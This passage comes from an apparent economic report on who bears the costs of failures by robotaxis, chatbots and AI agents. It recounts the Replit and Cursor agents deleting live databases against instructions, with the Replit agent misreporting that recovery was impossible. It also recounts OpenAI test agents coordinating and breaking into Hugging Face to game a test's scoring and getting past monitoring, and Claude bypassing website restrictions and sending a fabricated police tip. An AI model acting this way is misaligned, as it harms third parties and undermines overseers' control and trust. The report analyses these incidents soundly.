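Waymo has also had failures, and its safety record does not cover the roads where the most serious recent ones happened. It recalled 1,212 cars in May 2025 because of collisions with gates and chains, and about 3,000 in December 2025 because they might drive past stopped school buses. Such recalls are usually software updates, which cost far less than repairing thousands of cars in a workshop.

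Waymo halted freeway trips in May 2026 after its cars drove into construction zones. In June it recalled nearly 3,900 cars after at least 13 such incidents, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026). It resumed freeway trips at the end of July.

The fix failed in November, when three Waymo cars entered a closed section of Highway 101 near San Francisco and another appeared to try to get around a police car that was slowing traffic. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* reported that the DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways from 11 November, calling its driverless freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped using freeways everywhere, though the order covered only California. It also recalled 4,488 cars, with no final repair ready, according to *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*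 (Hale, 2026).

The first freeway pause may have briefly reduced Waymo's ridership. Its California rides averaged about 288,000 a week in July and August, 13% below their April peak, and then reached a record in September. Hubbard thinks the pause may explain the dip. If so, riders were reacting mainly to slower or unavailable trips, because they returned once the freeways reopened. Summer demand may also have played a part. It is too early to judge the effect of the November ban.

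Waymo's overall record continued to improve in the meantime. It reported 201 collisions in California in the third quarter, down from 291 in the second, despite driving 18% more miles. A company can become more reliable on average while still failing repeatedly in one dangerous situation.

Waymo said the Highway 101 incidents caused no injuries or collisions. Without an injury, nobody had grounds to sue and insurers had nothing to pay, and the people most at risk were road workers, not customers. The failure therefore put almost no market pressure on Waymo, but the DMV could act before anyone was hurt.

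### Tesla's less open record

Tesla is a useful test because its record is harder to examine than Waymo's. It began a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee in the passenger seat. Companies must report crashes to NHTSA, but in the service's first months Tesla had the agency withhold its crash descriptions as confidential business information. Companies don't have to report mileage, and IIHS found in July 2026 that only Waymo volunteered its driverless miles. Without Tesla's mileage, outsiders can't calculate its crash rate, so there is no good evidence that its robotaxis are safer or more dangerous than Waymo's.

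Tesla was worth around $1 trillion when it launched its robotaxi service, partly because investors expected robotaxis to become a large business. If investors assumed the worst about companies that withhold safety data, Tesla would have a strong reason to publish its own. Its valuation suggests that they didn't, though they may have had other grounds for confidence, such as Tesla's ability to build cars cheaply.

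The Benavides case concerned a different Tesla product, the driver-assistance system Autopilot. In 2019, a Tesla using Autopilot drove through a junction in Florida while its driver reached for a dropped phone. The car killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing by the road, and badly injured her boyfriend. Autopilot requires a person to supervise it, so it is not an automated agent as this report uses the term, but the victims were strictly third parties.

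In August 2025, a jury found Tesla one third responsible. It set compensatory damages at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla had rejected a $60 million settlement offer, and it contested the verdict. The plaintiffs had also accused Tesla of withholding data from the car.

The $243 million total is more than a hundred times Cruise's fines, but only about 0.025% of Tesla's market value at the time. Tesla's shares fell by about 2% that day, but the whole US market fell by almost as much, so the share price is weak evidence of how investors judged the verdict. Buyers' reactions are just as hard to judge. Tesla sold fewer cars in 2025 than in 2024, but stronger competition, an ageing range of models and its chief executive's politics are at least as likely to be the reason.

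Cruise's fines were trivial, but a regulator ended its business in California, whereas a court made Tesla pay heavily for one death without threatening its business.

### Market pressure or regulation?

A permit is powerful because the cost of losing it doesn't depend on what victims can recover in court. At an assumed fare of $20, Waymo's California rides brought in about $1 million a day in September 2026, so a full suspension would cost it more in three days than all of Cruise's fines. Waymo would lose that revenue even if the people in danger were strangers. The permit therefore gives it a reason to protect third parties, which customers can't be relied on to demand, although suspending the permit wouldn't compensate anyone who was hurt.

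A regulator may also hesitate to act on a moderate danger if its only sanction under a permit is to close a company's whole service. The DMV's 2026 order was narrower than its 2023 one, barring Waymo from freeways but not from city streets.

Several other conditions helped. The harm to the pedestrian was physical and public, unlike a slightly wrong answer from a chatbot, and investigators could recover video of it. Federal rules had required crash reports since 2021, which allowed researchers to compare companies. Waymo was ready to carry the passengers Cruise could no longer serve. If Cruise had been the only robotaxi company, GM would have had more reason to wait for Cruise to get its permits back.

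The market partly determined the outcome, since GM chose to stop funding Cruise and investors put $16 billion into Waymo. But both decisions came after the state had taken Cruise off the road. There is no sign that riders abandoned Cruise in the three weeks between the crash and the suspension, and GM had kept investing while Cruise's cars crashed about four times as often as Waymo's. The case is better described as regulation acting through the market. The DMV decided who could sell rides, and investors then decided that Cruise, without permits, was no longer worth its cost.

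## Business chatbots and coding agents: who pays for their errors

A company needs no permit to put a chatbot on its website or to let a coding agent, a program that writes and runs software, work on its database. Without a licensing regulator like the one that stopped Cruise, most of the pressure on vendors has to come from customers, courts and competitors. Four incidents between 2022 and 2026 are documented publicly well enough to show who paid.

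### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022, on the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It answered that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The actual policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow claims after the trip. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, applied on time and got no refund, although an Air Canada employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

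In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal found the airline negligent, reasoning that a company is responsible for everything on its website, and ordered it to pay C$812.02. Air Canada had earlier offered a $200 coupon.

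Of that sum, C$650.88 refunded what Moffatt had overpaid, so losing the case cost the airline C$161.14 in interest and fees, plus staff time. If ten passengers had received the same wrong answer and only Moffatt had sued, Air Canada would have been about C$5,700 better off than if it had charged them all the reduced fare. It would have lost money only if more than 80% of them had sued. In the formula from the first section, F was negative for this error, so the airline's main reasons to fix the chatbot were to avoid annoying customers and attracting bad publicity.

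Air Canada said that its contract terms protected it but never gave the tribunal a copy, so the tribunal rejected the defence for lack of proof. A company that submits its terms might succeed with the same defence. The decision doesn't name the chatbot's developer, and only Air Canada, as the deployer, had to pay.

### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent, which writes and runs software from instructions in plain English, deleted the live database of an app that Jason Lemkin had been building with it for nine days. Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for founders of software companies. According to SaaStr, the database held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. Lemkin had ordered a code freeze, so the agent was not supposed to change anything. After the deletion, the agent wrongly answered that he could not recover the data. Fortune (2025) reported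 that he recovered it manually, so the lasting loss was mostly his time.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation, according to NDTV. Within days, Replit began separating customers' development databases from their live ones. It also improved its tools for undoing changes and started work on a mode in which the agent can only plan.

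Lemkin had written that he would "never trust" Replit again, as quoted in California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*. But he kept using it and has since built more than ten apps with it and presented them at Replit, according to SaaStr. Replit's chief executive and president also came to SaaStr's 2026 conference. Lemkin isn't a typical customer, though, because his posts reach many potential buyers, which gave Replit an unusually good reason to win him back.

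The incident had no visible effect on the company's revenue. The first two figures below come from Replit, as reported in *Replit hits $3B valuation on $150 million annualized revenue* (Bort, 2025). The last two are estimates from *Replit passes $500M/year* (Asplund, 2026).

| Date | Replit's annualised revenue |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | $100 million |
| September 2025 | $150 million |
| End of 2025 | $300 million |
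| April 2026 | $525 million |

Investors valued Replit at $3 billion two months after the deletion and at $9 billion in March 2026. But Replit could easily have lost business over the deletion without these valuations showing it. At the rate it grew between June and September, it would have made up a 5% loss of revenue in less than two weeks. Its competitors were growing quickly too. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, passed $1 billion in annualised revenue in September 2026 (Cognition 2026).

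### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations and payments. Its founder, Jer Crane, was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model, and kept the company's data with a hosting company called Railway. On Friday 24 April 2026, the agent deleted that data. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, gives the sequence:

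1. The agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when the login details it had been using didn't match.
2. It searched for other credentials and found a token, a kind of password for programs, in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but it gave access to everything in the account.
3. The agent used it to delete a storage volume, which turned out to hold the live database. Railway's programming interface asked for no confirmation.
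4. The backups stored with the volume disappeared too, and the newest other copy Crane could find was three months old.

Crane had given the agent written safety rules, and Cursor's instructions to the model forbade destructive commands unless the user asked for them. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken. That list is weak evidence of why it broke them, because a language model can write a plausible account without any record of what caused its earlier output.

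On Saturday morning, people came to collect rental cars and the rental companies could not find their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and e-mails. The companies had not chosen Cursor, Claude or Railway, and probably didn't know that PocketOS used them.

Railway restored the data on Sunday, within 30 minutes of its chief executive contacting Crane, according to Leib (2026) in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. Railway had kept separate disaster backups, but the deletion had made them look unavailable. Crane had already contacted lawyers. Neither Crane nor Railway has reported any payment for the lost weekend, so PocketOS and the rental companies appear to have borne the cost.

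Several firms had contributed to the failure, which made it hard to hold any of them responsible. Crane blamed Cursor and Railway and left the question of Anthropic's responsibility for later. Railway's chief executive described a "rogue customer AI" that had been given too powerful a token. Crane said that Railway offered no way to limit a token's powers. Abdelwahab replied on Railway's blog, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that narrower tokens existed but that the process for creating one steered users towards the broadest. If each of four parties expects to bear a quarter of a loss, each has only a quarter of the incentive to prevent it, even though any one of them could have done so.

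Railway could have prevented the loss most easily. Its website already delayed deletions by 48 hours so that customers could change their minds, and within days the company added the same delay to its programming interface. It had received at least one warning. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on its support forum, another customer reported losing data through the same command 11 days before Crane did. An employee answered that the deletion was immediate and permanent.

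Crane's post received 6.8 million views, and Railway restored his data. The publicity probably helped, though Railway's support staff may also not have known that the disaster backups covered such cases. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a later customer who had damaged a database asked for the same help and was told that Railway keeps a copy when someone deletes a whole volume, but not when a command erases data inside one.

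SpaceX completed a $60 billion purchase of Cursor's parent company in August 2026, according to The State of AI. OpenAI then gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor with models, because it didn't trust SpaceX to respect its terms of service and not because of deleted databases.

### The disputed outage at Amazon

In March 2026, Amazon held a meeting about several outages of its shopping site. According to Fortune (2026), the Financial Times cited internal documents that described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the causes. One outage lost Amazon about 120,000 orders, according to press reports.

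Amazon disputes much of this. It says only one of the outages involved an AI tool, and no AI-written code was at fault. According to Amazon, an engineer followed wrong advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the mistake spread further than it should have. Amazon also says the Financial Times corrected some of its first claims. By Amazon's account, the tool was not an automated agent as this report uses the term, because a person acted on its advice.

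If an average order was worth $50, the lost orders came to $6 million. That is about four minutes of Amazon's 2025 sales, which were more than $700 billion, and many shoppers will have ordered later. Amazon bore much of the loss, as did the independent sellers who account for more than half of the items it sells. Amazon's statement does not mention compensating them. The company says it fixed the issue and updated its internal guidance.

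A separate incident at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, involved its own coding tool, Kiro. Amazon blamed badly configured access controls and said that no customer had asked about the interruption, but it still made a second engineer's review mandatory for access to live systems. This is an example of a deployer becoming more careful without losing business. Amazon had an extra reason to be careful because it also sells Kiro to other companies.

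### What the vendors' contracts promise

Most business customers agree in advance to bear losses like these. In 2025, OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard business terms both capped liability at roughly one year's fees and excluded lost profits, as such terms usually do. Neither company promised accurate output. OpenAI promised that its service would match its documentation in all material respects, while Anthropic supplied its service "as is".

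A small company paying an assumed $200 a month for a model could recover at most $2,400 under such a cap. PocketOS would have had an even weaker claim against Anthropic, because it used Claude through Cursor. Cyber insurance may not cover the loss either. Salangsang (2026) points out in *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* that these policies are usually written for losses caused by an intruder.

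Both vendors did accept one large risk by promising to defend customers against claims that the service or its output infringed intellectual property. Vendors began to offer this protection widely in 2023, when copyright lawsuits were making corporate buyers nervous. So customers who all worry about the same risk can get vendors to take it on. Copyright was an easier case than deleted data, though, because the vendor had chosen the training data and the customer could do little about it. When an agent deletes a database, the vendor can usually point to something the customer did wrong.

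Software developer Alexey Grigorev's AI agent destroyed the live version of his website and a database with years of course material. Because of a setup error on his new laptop, the agent had mistaken the live system for duplicates. AWS's support staff helped him restore the data. Fortune (2026) reported that he blamed himself for having "over-relied on the AI agent". A customer who thinks the failure was his own fault isn't likely to punish the vendor.

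### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

A buyer who wants to avoid such failures has to know how often an agent fails, but the success rates that vendors advertise are easy to misread. If an agent succeeds on 90% of tries and the tries are independent, its chance of succeeding eight times in a row is 0.9⁸, or about 43%.

| Success rate on one try | At least one success in 8 | 8 successes in a row | 100 successes in a row |
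|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% | practically zero |
| 90% | over 99.99% | 43% | 0.003% |
| 99% | over 99.99% | 92% | 37% |
| 99.9% | over 99.99% | 99% | 90% |

The second column applies to demonstrations, because the vendor can show the try that worked. A business that hands over its customer service needs the consistency measured in the last column. Raising the success rate per task from 99% to 99.9% increases the chance of completing 100 tasks without an error from 37% to 90%, even though the improvement looks trivial in a demonstration.

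Real failures aren't independent, which can help the buyer. One agent might fail at random on a tenth of all tries, while another always fails on the same tenth of tasks. Both succeed 90% of the time, but the second is much more useful because the buyer can find out which tasks it can't do and give those to a person.

Rabanser and colleagues designed their consistency measures, part of a set of twelve reliability metrics, to capture this difference. In their first version, which covered 14 models, consistency scores ranged from 30% to 75%, according to a summary on daily.dev. Larger models were not always more reliable. Predictability, meaning whether an agent can tell when it is likely to fail, was the weakest of the four dimensions. Their comments on agent security for Princeton University add that these problems occur without any attacker trying to mislead the agent.

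An agent's errors cost more to catch when the buyer can't predict which results are wrong. Suppose an agent fails on 1,000 of 10,000 tasks, and a person can check a result for $2. If the agent's stated confidence identifies exactly the tasks it got wrong, the buyer can catch every failure for $2,000. If its confidence is uninformative, the buyer has to check all 10,000 results to catch them, which costs $20,000. A buyer might well pay more for an agent with informative confidence, but only if someone has measured the difference.

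Usually nobody has measured how often an agent fails. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan write in *New Paper*, a post about the study, that the industry lacks good ways to measure reliability and has not agreed on what the word means. Crane's experience fits that description. He had paid for the most expensive model available to him, and Cursor's documentation described "destructive guardrails" that could stop commands from damaging a live system. After the deletion, he collected earlier complaints about Cursor, including one about a bug that a member of its team had acknowledged in December 2025. These public complaints don't show Cursor's failure rate without the number of tasks that went well, just as Tesla's crash reports don't show its crash rate without its mileage.

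### What buyers choose

The clearest recent evidence on buyers is about price. On 30 July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of a small model, GPT-5.6 Luna, by 80%. Less than three weeks later, Replit made Luna the default for its paying subscribers (Forlini, 2026, *Replit taps OpenAI's low-cost Luna model for new 'Free Mode'*). Replit's president, Michele Catasta, said that many tasks need only "smaller models that are faster and more affordable". He also called Luna reliable but gave no failure rate. Replit still sends harder tasks to other models, so capability also matters to it.

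Choosing a cheaper model that fails more often can be sensible when the errors are ordinary. Suppose a cheap model charges 10 cents per task and a better one charges 50 cents. If a failure costs the user $20 in extra work, the cheap model is the better buy if its failure rate is less than 2 percentage points higher. A busy user could notice a difference of that size over a thousand or so tasks. But if the failure deletes a database and costs $50,000, the cheap model is worth using only if it causes fewer than one extra deletion per 125,000 tasks. No user can check that by experience. It is therefore much easier for buyers to reward an agent for making fewer everyday mistakes than for avoiding rare disasters.

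Replit pays OpenAI for the model, so the default saves Replit money, but the subscriber bears most of the loss if the model fails. Subscribers do gain something, because tasks done in Free Mode don't use up the limited budget in their subscription.

Some buyers pay for reliability, but they pay someone other than the agent's vendor. CodeRabbit, which reviews code written by AI agents, raised $143 million at a valuation of $1.5 billion (Dina, 2026, *CodeRabbit raised $143m to read the code AI wrote*). Investors evidently expect many companies to want a second check. This arrangement is efficient if an outside reviewer can catch errors more cheaply than the vendor could prevent them. But customers bear both the vendor's errors and the review fees, and the vendor has less reason to fix its mistakes.

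Lemkin, Crane and Grigorev all kept using AI agents. Crane told ABC News that he was "extremely bullish on AI" and that it would be stupid not to use it every day. He may well be right about his own business. If agents save a company $100,000 a year and carry a 1% yearly risk of a $500,000 disaster, the expected loss is only $5,000 a year. The rental companies' lost Saturday counts in that calculation only if they leave PocketOS or make it compensate them. But three people who talked to reporters are a poor sample, since a customer who quietly cancels a subscription doesn't make the news. Replit, Railway and Cursor have not published retention figures like those that showed whether CrowdStrike's customers stayed.

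Repeat customers plausibly still discipline these vendors. Replit and Railway both changed their products within days, without a court order and before they had visibly lost any business. Their subscribers can often leave more easily than a company can replace its security software. Both vendors were also growing fast or hoping to, and in Klein and Leffler's model a firm that expects growth has more to lose by disappointing customers. Lemkin and Crane put pressure on them by warning other buyers in public, which is easier for a customer than leaving and can do the vendor more harm.

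But the changes were basic precautions that competition had not produced earlier. Programmers separated test and live databases long before Replit's agent existed. Railway's customers had asked for tokens with narrower permissions for years, according to Crane, and its chief executive said that most of the improvements were already in development. Vendors also did not learn from each other's failures. Nine months after Replit's agent deleted a live database against instructions, Cursor's agent did the same on Railway's servers.

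Businesses therefore seem to choose agents on price and capability, while how quickly a vendor repairs a widely seen failure depends on its fear of bad publicity. That fear protects a customer with a large audience better than one who posts on a support forum. It does almost nothing for people like the rental companies, who don't know which agent their supplier uses and so can't warn anyone about it.

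## The OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face and its commercial aftermath

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers. The car rental companies that lost a Saturday's bookings had chosen PocketOS as their supplier, but Hugging Face did not sell, operate or buy OpenAI's agents, so it was a third party in the strict sense. OpenAI is one of the largest AI developers and the break-in was front-page news, so if markets penalize developers for harming third parties, some sign of it should appear in this case.

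### A test that escaped

The agents were taking a hacking test that OpenAI uses to decide what safeguards a model needs. OpenAI meant them to work separately and without internet access. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages and about 700 joined the attack. It concluded that many of the agents had impossible tasks and attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the test was scored.

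OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents had misunderstood the scoring, so the attack did not improve their scores. But they ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. They also got into an application at Modal, another cloud company, and took control of a research cluster at OpenAI itself. OpenAI's customers lost no data, and its products kept working.

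OpenAI had a warning about six weeks before the attack. In late May, one of its teams noticed an agent leaving messages and using the internet without permission. The managers who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant the agent's behavior was, and testing resumed. Knight Capital similarly missed warnings when 97 e-mails went unread.

OpenAI already had software that reads the reasoning a model writes down as it works and flags misbehaviour. The company used it to monitor many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not this test. OpenAI later calculated that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also found that the safeguards on its public products can make such behaviour over 100 times less likely.

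The safeguards were therefore strongest where customers could be hurt and weaker where the people at risk were strangers and OpenAI's own researchers. We would expect this pattern from a firm that mainly guards against losses it would bear itself. However, part of the pattern has a more innocent explanation, which is that a test of what a model can do is less informative with the safeguards switched on. That doesn't explain why nobody monitored the test, but OpenAI did monitor other internal work that no customer saw, so an oversight seems at least as likely as indifference.

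### Hugging Face asked for computing power

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before anyone had publicly connected it with OpenAI. It then published a 23-page report, to which OpenAI contributed (Fortune, 2026). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, thought there had been "no malicious intent" by OpenAI, according to *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026).

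TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026) reports that Delangue did not sue. He asked OpenAI for the full records of what the agents did, so that researchers could study them, and for $100 million worth of computing power, so that Hugging Face's users could build defences against such attacks. OpenAI had agreed to neither request by 27 July, according to *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026).

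The $100 million is not an estimate of the damage. Hugging Face had to investigate the attack and repair its systems, but OpenAI doesn't estimate those costs or mention compensation in its account. Nor does it respond there to Delangue's request for the agents' full records, although it did let METR study about 1,300 of them.

On 3 September, OpenAI pledged ten times as much to other organisations. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) describes a package of AI tools, training and technical help for US operators of essential services. The pledge may do a lot of good. It may also cost OpenAI less than $1 billion, since a company can supply its own tools for less than it charges for them. The pledge is closer to a charitable programme than to damages, because OpenAI chose the amount and the recipients.

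### The costs OpenAI imposed on itself

OpenAI's largest known cost came from its own decision to pause reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, on the latest models it meant to release. By late August some of this training was slowly resuming, but the largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI reported "significant cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no amount. Only part of this cost was due to the break-in, because OpenAI was also preparing for the abilities of Astra, its next model.

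OpenAI also now requires software to monitor the reasoning of every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, whenever it trains or tests the model with access to tools. The most serious alerts go to staff, who have 30 minutes to establish that an alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company also set clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

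OpenAI announced all this a month before the first lawsuit over the break-in. Like CrowdStrike and Replit, it repaired the fault before a court ordered it to. It had a direct reason to do so, since the same agents had taken over part of its own network, and researchers and executives across the industry were pressing it for an explanation. If the agents had attacked only Hugging Face, OpenAI would have had less to lose from a repeat.

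### Two lawsuits, neither for the victim

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit, filed the first lawsuit on 29 September. It accuses OpenAI of breaking California's anti-hacking law and wants a court to bar the company and its agents from entering other people's computers without permission. LASST is not asking for damages, and Hugging Face is not a party (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). LASST argues that it has the right to sue because it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack. OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit".

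LASST relies partly on AB 316, a California law that bars a company from defending itself by arguing that its AI caused the harm on its own. LASST still has to show that OpenAI broke the anti-hacking law. Such laws usually apply to people who knowingly enter a computer without permission, and OpenAI maintains that no human directed the attack. The court may have to decide whether a company can act "knowingly" when no person directed its software.

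California sued OpenAI on 16 November. Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* rests on two state laws. The first prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. Bonta, who calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", argues that OpenAI broke this law by promising strict safeguards while using a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. The second lets public officials stop a public nuisance, meaning something that harms or endangers the community at large.

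Ordinary liability usually depends on a victim who sues. Hugging Face chose not to, and most people whom a future attack might endanger have no loss to sue over yet. The nuisance claim addresses this weakness by letting the state act for all of them at once. In its announcement, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), California Attorney General Bonta's office argued, much as an economist would about externalised costs, that the public should not be "forced to bear the cost of protecting themselves" from OpenAI's experiments.

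Bonta wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up the profits from its allegedly risky practices, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). Those profits would be hard to calculate. The test itself earned nothing, so the sum could be trivial if the court counts only direct profits. But OpenAI uses such tests to develop the models it sells, and if the court also counts profits from those models, the order could cover a large part of its business.

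OpenAI and Bonta give different accounts of how OpenAI discovered the attack. OpenAI says that its own monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, that its staff connected the alarm with Hugging Face the next day, and that it then notified Hugging Face. Bonta says OpenAI has claimed that it learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face. In both accounts, OpenAI discovered that its agents were responsible more than a week after the attack began.

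Bonta repeated his accusations in a newsletter six days after filing the lawsuit, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Because the case is so new, it is hard to estimate what OpenAI will eventually pay. Even if California wins completely, Hugging Face might not be compensated.

### Looking for a commercial penalty

If customers had punished OpenAI for the break-in, some would have cancelled contracts or signed fewer new ones, and its revenue and user numbers would have grown more slowly than its rivals'. Investors might also have offered less for its shares. There is little public evidence of how customers responded, and the clearest example is evidence against punishment. Replit made OpenAI's Luna its default model within about a month of OpenAI admitting the break-in on 21 July. Replit had reason to care about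 disobedient agents, because it had suffered its own scandal over one a year earlier.

Price is the simplest explanation for Replit's choice, but a customer might also reason that the behavior of an experimental model running without its usual safeguards is weak evidence of how a small commercial one will behave. OpenAI itself ended its relationship with Cursor, so that break is not a counterexample.

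OpenAI's launches don't show an obvious penalty either. It released Astra, then its most advanced model, by early September, about six weeks after admitting its role in the attack. The Straits Times noted that Astra could sometimes evade human monitoring. The halted training run may still cause OpenAI to lose customers later if a rival releases a better model in the meantime, but that loss would look like ordinary competition.

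Revenue figures would not settle the question, even if they covered every month and every developer. The whole industry is growing so fast that new sales could hide the loss of customers, as they could have at Replit. The usual remedy is to compare the company with its rivals before and after the event, but several other things changed at the same time:

- OpenAI cut the price of Luna by 80% nine days after its admission. If customers then used Luna three times as much, OpenAI's revenue from it would still fall by 40%, and an outsider could mistake that for a punishment.
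- Astra probably brought in new business that would hide any losses.
- At least eight states were already suing OpenAI over harm that they attribute to ChatGPT, including harm to children. Customers who left may have been reacting to that.
- Anthropic, an obvious company to compare it with, disclosed incidents of its own in October. Some buyers may also have become warier of every developer's agents, which would reduce sales across the industry without opening a gap between OpenAI and its rivals.

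There is therefore no clean comparison. A very large penalty, such as the loss of a third of OpenAI's customers, would probably have been visible, but a loss of 2% or 3% would not. One would also expect a small penalty, because OpenAI's customers were unharmed and Hugging Face had no purchases connected with this test to withhold.

### Anthropic reports on itself

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including federal, state and local government sites. These actions included submitting forms it should not have, getting around restrictions on public data and using basic software flaws to run commands, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a made-up tip about a homicide.

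Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. This protects third parties but could make the evaluations less reliable, because a model may behave differently on a copy of the web than on the real one.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
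|---|---|---|
| Who went public first | Hugging Face, five days before OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Where it happened | Internal tests | Internal tests and internal use |
| Main change | More monitoring, paused training | No live web access in internal evaluations |
| Government response | California's lawsuit | A White House directive to AI firms |

The two responses are not a fair test of whether governments reward candour, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers over several days, while Anthropic judged its own incidents less serious than earlier ones. The table shows, however, that OpenAI had much less choice than Anthropic about disclosing its incident.

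### Does it pay to report a failure?

Suppose a developer finds a failure that nobody else knows about. Reporting it costs R in lawsuits, lost sales and staff time. Hiding it costs nothing unless it comes out, which happens with probability q and then costs C. Leaving aside any reward for honesty, the developer gains by reporting only if

R < q · C.

If reporting an incident costs a developer $50 million and an exposed cover-up costs $200 million, reporting is cheaper on average when the chance of exposure is above 25%. That chance was high for OpenAI once Hugging Face had found the intruders, so OpenAI's admission is weak evidence that developers volunteer bad news. Anthropic's case is stronger evidence because an anonymous tip on a police website might never have been traced to Claude. At a 5% chance of exposure, an exposed cover-up would have to cost more than $1 billion for reporting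 to be the cheaper choice.

There is good evidence that disclosure makes a company a target. LASST quotes OpenAI's account of the test. Bonta cites an October report in which OpenAI revealed that internal agents could disable monitoring, and he uses the company's years of warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks to argue that it knew the danger. OpenAI also told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. That count comes without a total to compare it with, and METR reports that this one series of tests launched tens of thousands of agents, but the count was bound to feature in a lawsuit. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that California was singling the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Anthropic's report supports the claim that other major labs have identified the problem too.

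Press coverage adds to the disadvantages of reporting failures. Southern's headline said Anthropic's Claude bypassed "site limits", while Moon (2026), *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*, described the same disclosure in much more alarming terms. A rival that reports nothing gets no headline, even if its agents behave worse. Developers may also look less hard for failures, because a company can't be asked about incidents it never counted.

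In a footnote, METR's investigators acknowledged that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected their judgement calls in drafting and redaction. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, although METR stands by its conclusions and says it noted the important redactions. The public got a more detailed account than OpenAI was obliged to give, but the investigators had a reason to be tactful.

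The evidence on the other side mostly concerns the harm to firms from saying too little. Cruise lost its permits after failing to tell regulators that its car had dragged a pedestrian. In his complaint, Bonta accuses OpenAI of "stonewalling" him and of running unsafe tests, so a fuller answer to his subpoenas might have weakened his case. Early reassurances can also backfire. On 28 July, OpenAI reported no evidence of similar behaviour by other models or agents, according to Malwarebytes' *OpenAI explains how its AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026). By the autumn, LASST was listing other attacks, including one in May on RubyGems, a library of shared code. OpenAI may not have found them by July, but its statement now looks like an attempt to play down the problem.

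None of this is a reward from customers for candour. No large buyer has publicly chosen Anthropic or OpenAI because of that company's disclosures, and a buyer would struggle to tell an honest developer with many failures from a careless one. Developers seem to report failures mainly because a victim, a regulator or a researcher might reveal them first. The pressure to report is therefore strongest for spectacular attacks on companies with good security teams, and weakest for small intrusions that their victims never notice.

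## How investors respond when AI systems fail

OpenAI was not publicly traded when its agents broke into Hugging Face, so there was no share price from which to measure investors' reaction. But listed companies have had enough AI failures for researchers to study many of them together. These studies cover many kinds of AI system, not only automated agents, and help to show whether investors react to all the harm a failure does or only to the part the company will have to pay for.

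### Inaccuracy costs shareholders more than unfairness

In *Are companies better off with AI?*, Song, Deng and Wang (2024) ran an event study of 120 failures of AI services at listed companies. The companies lost value on average, and recent failures had a stronger effect than older ones. Accuracy errors cost shareholders most, followed by failures of safety, privacy and fairness, in that order.

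Few people would rank the harms that way, since an injury is usually worse than a wrong answer. But we would expect this ranking if investors were estimating lost sales. Customers will buy less of a service that gives wrong answers, while the people it treats unfairly, such as rejected job applicants, are often not its customers. The ranking could also arise if the safety failures in the sample happened to be minor.

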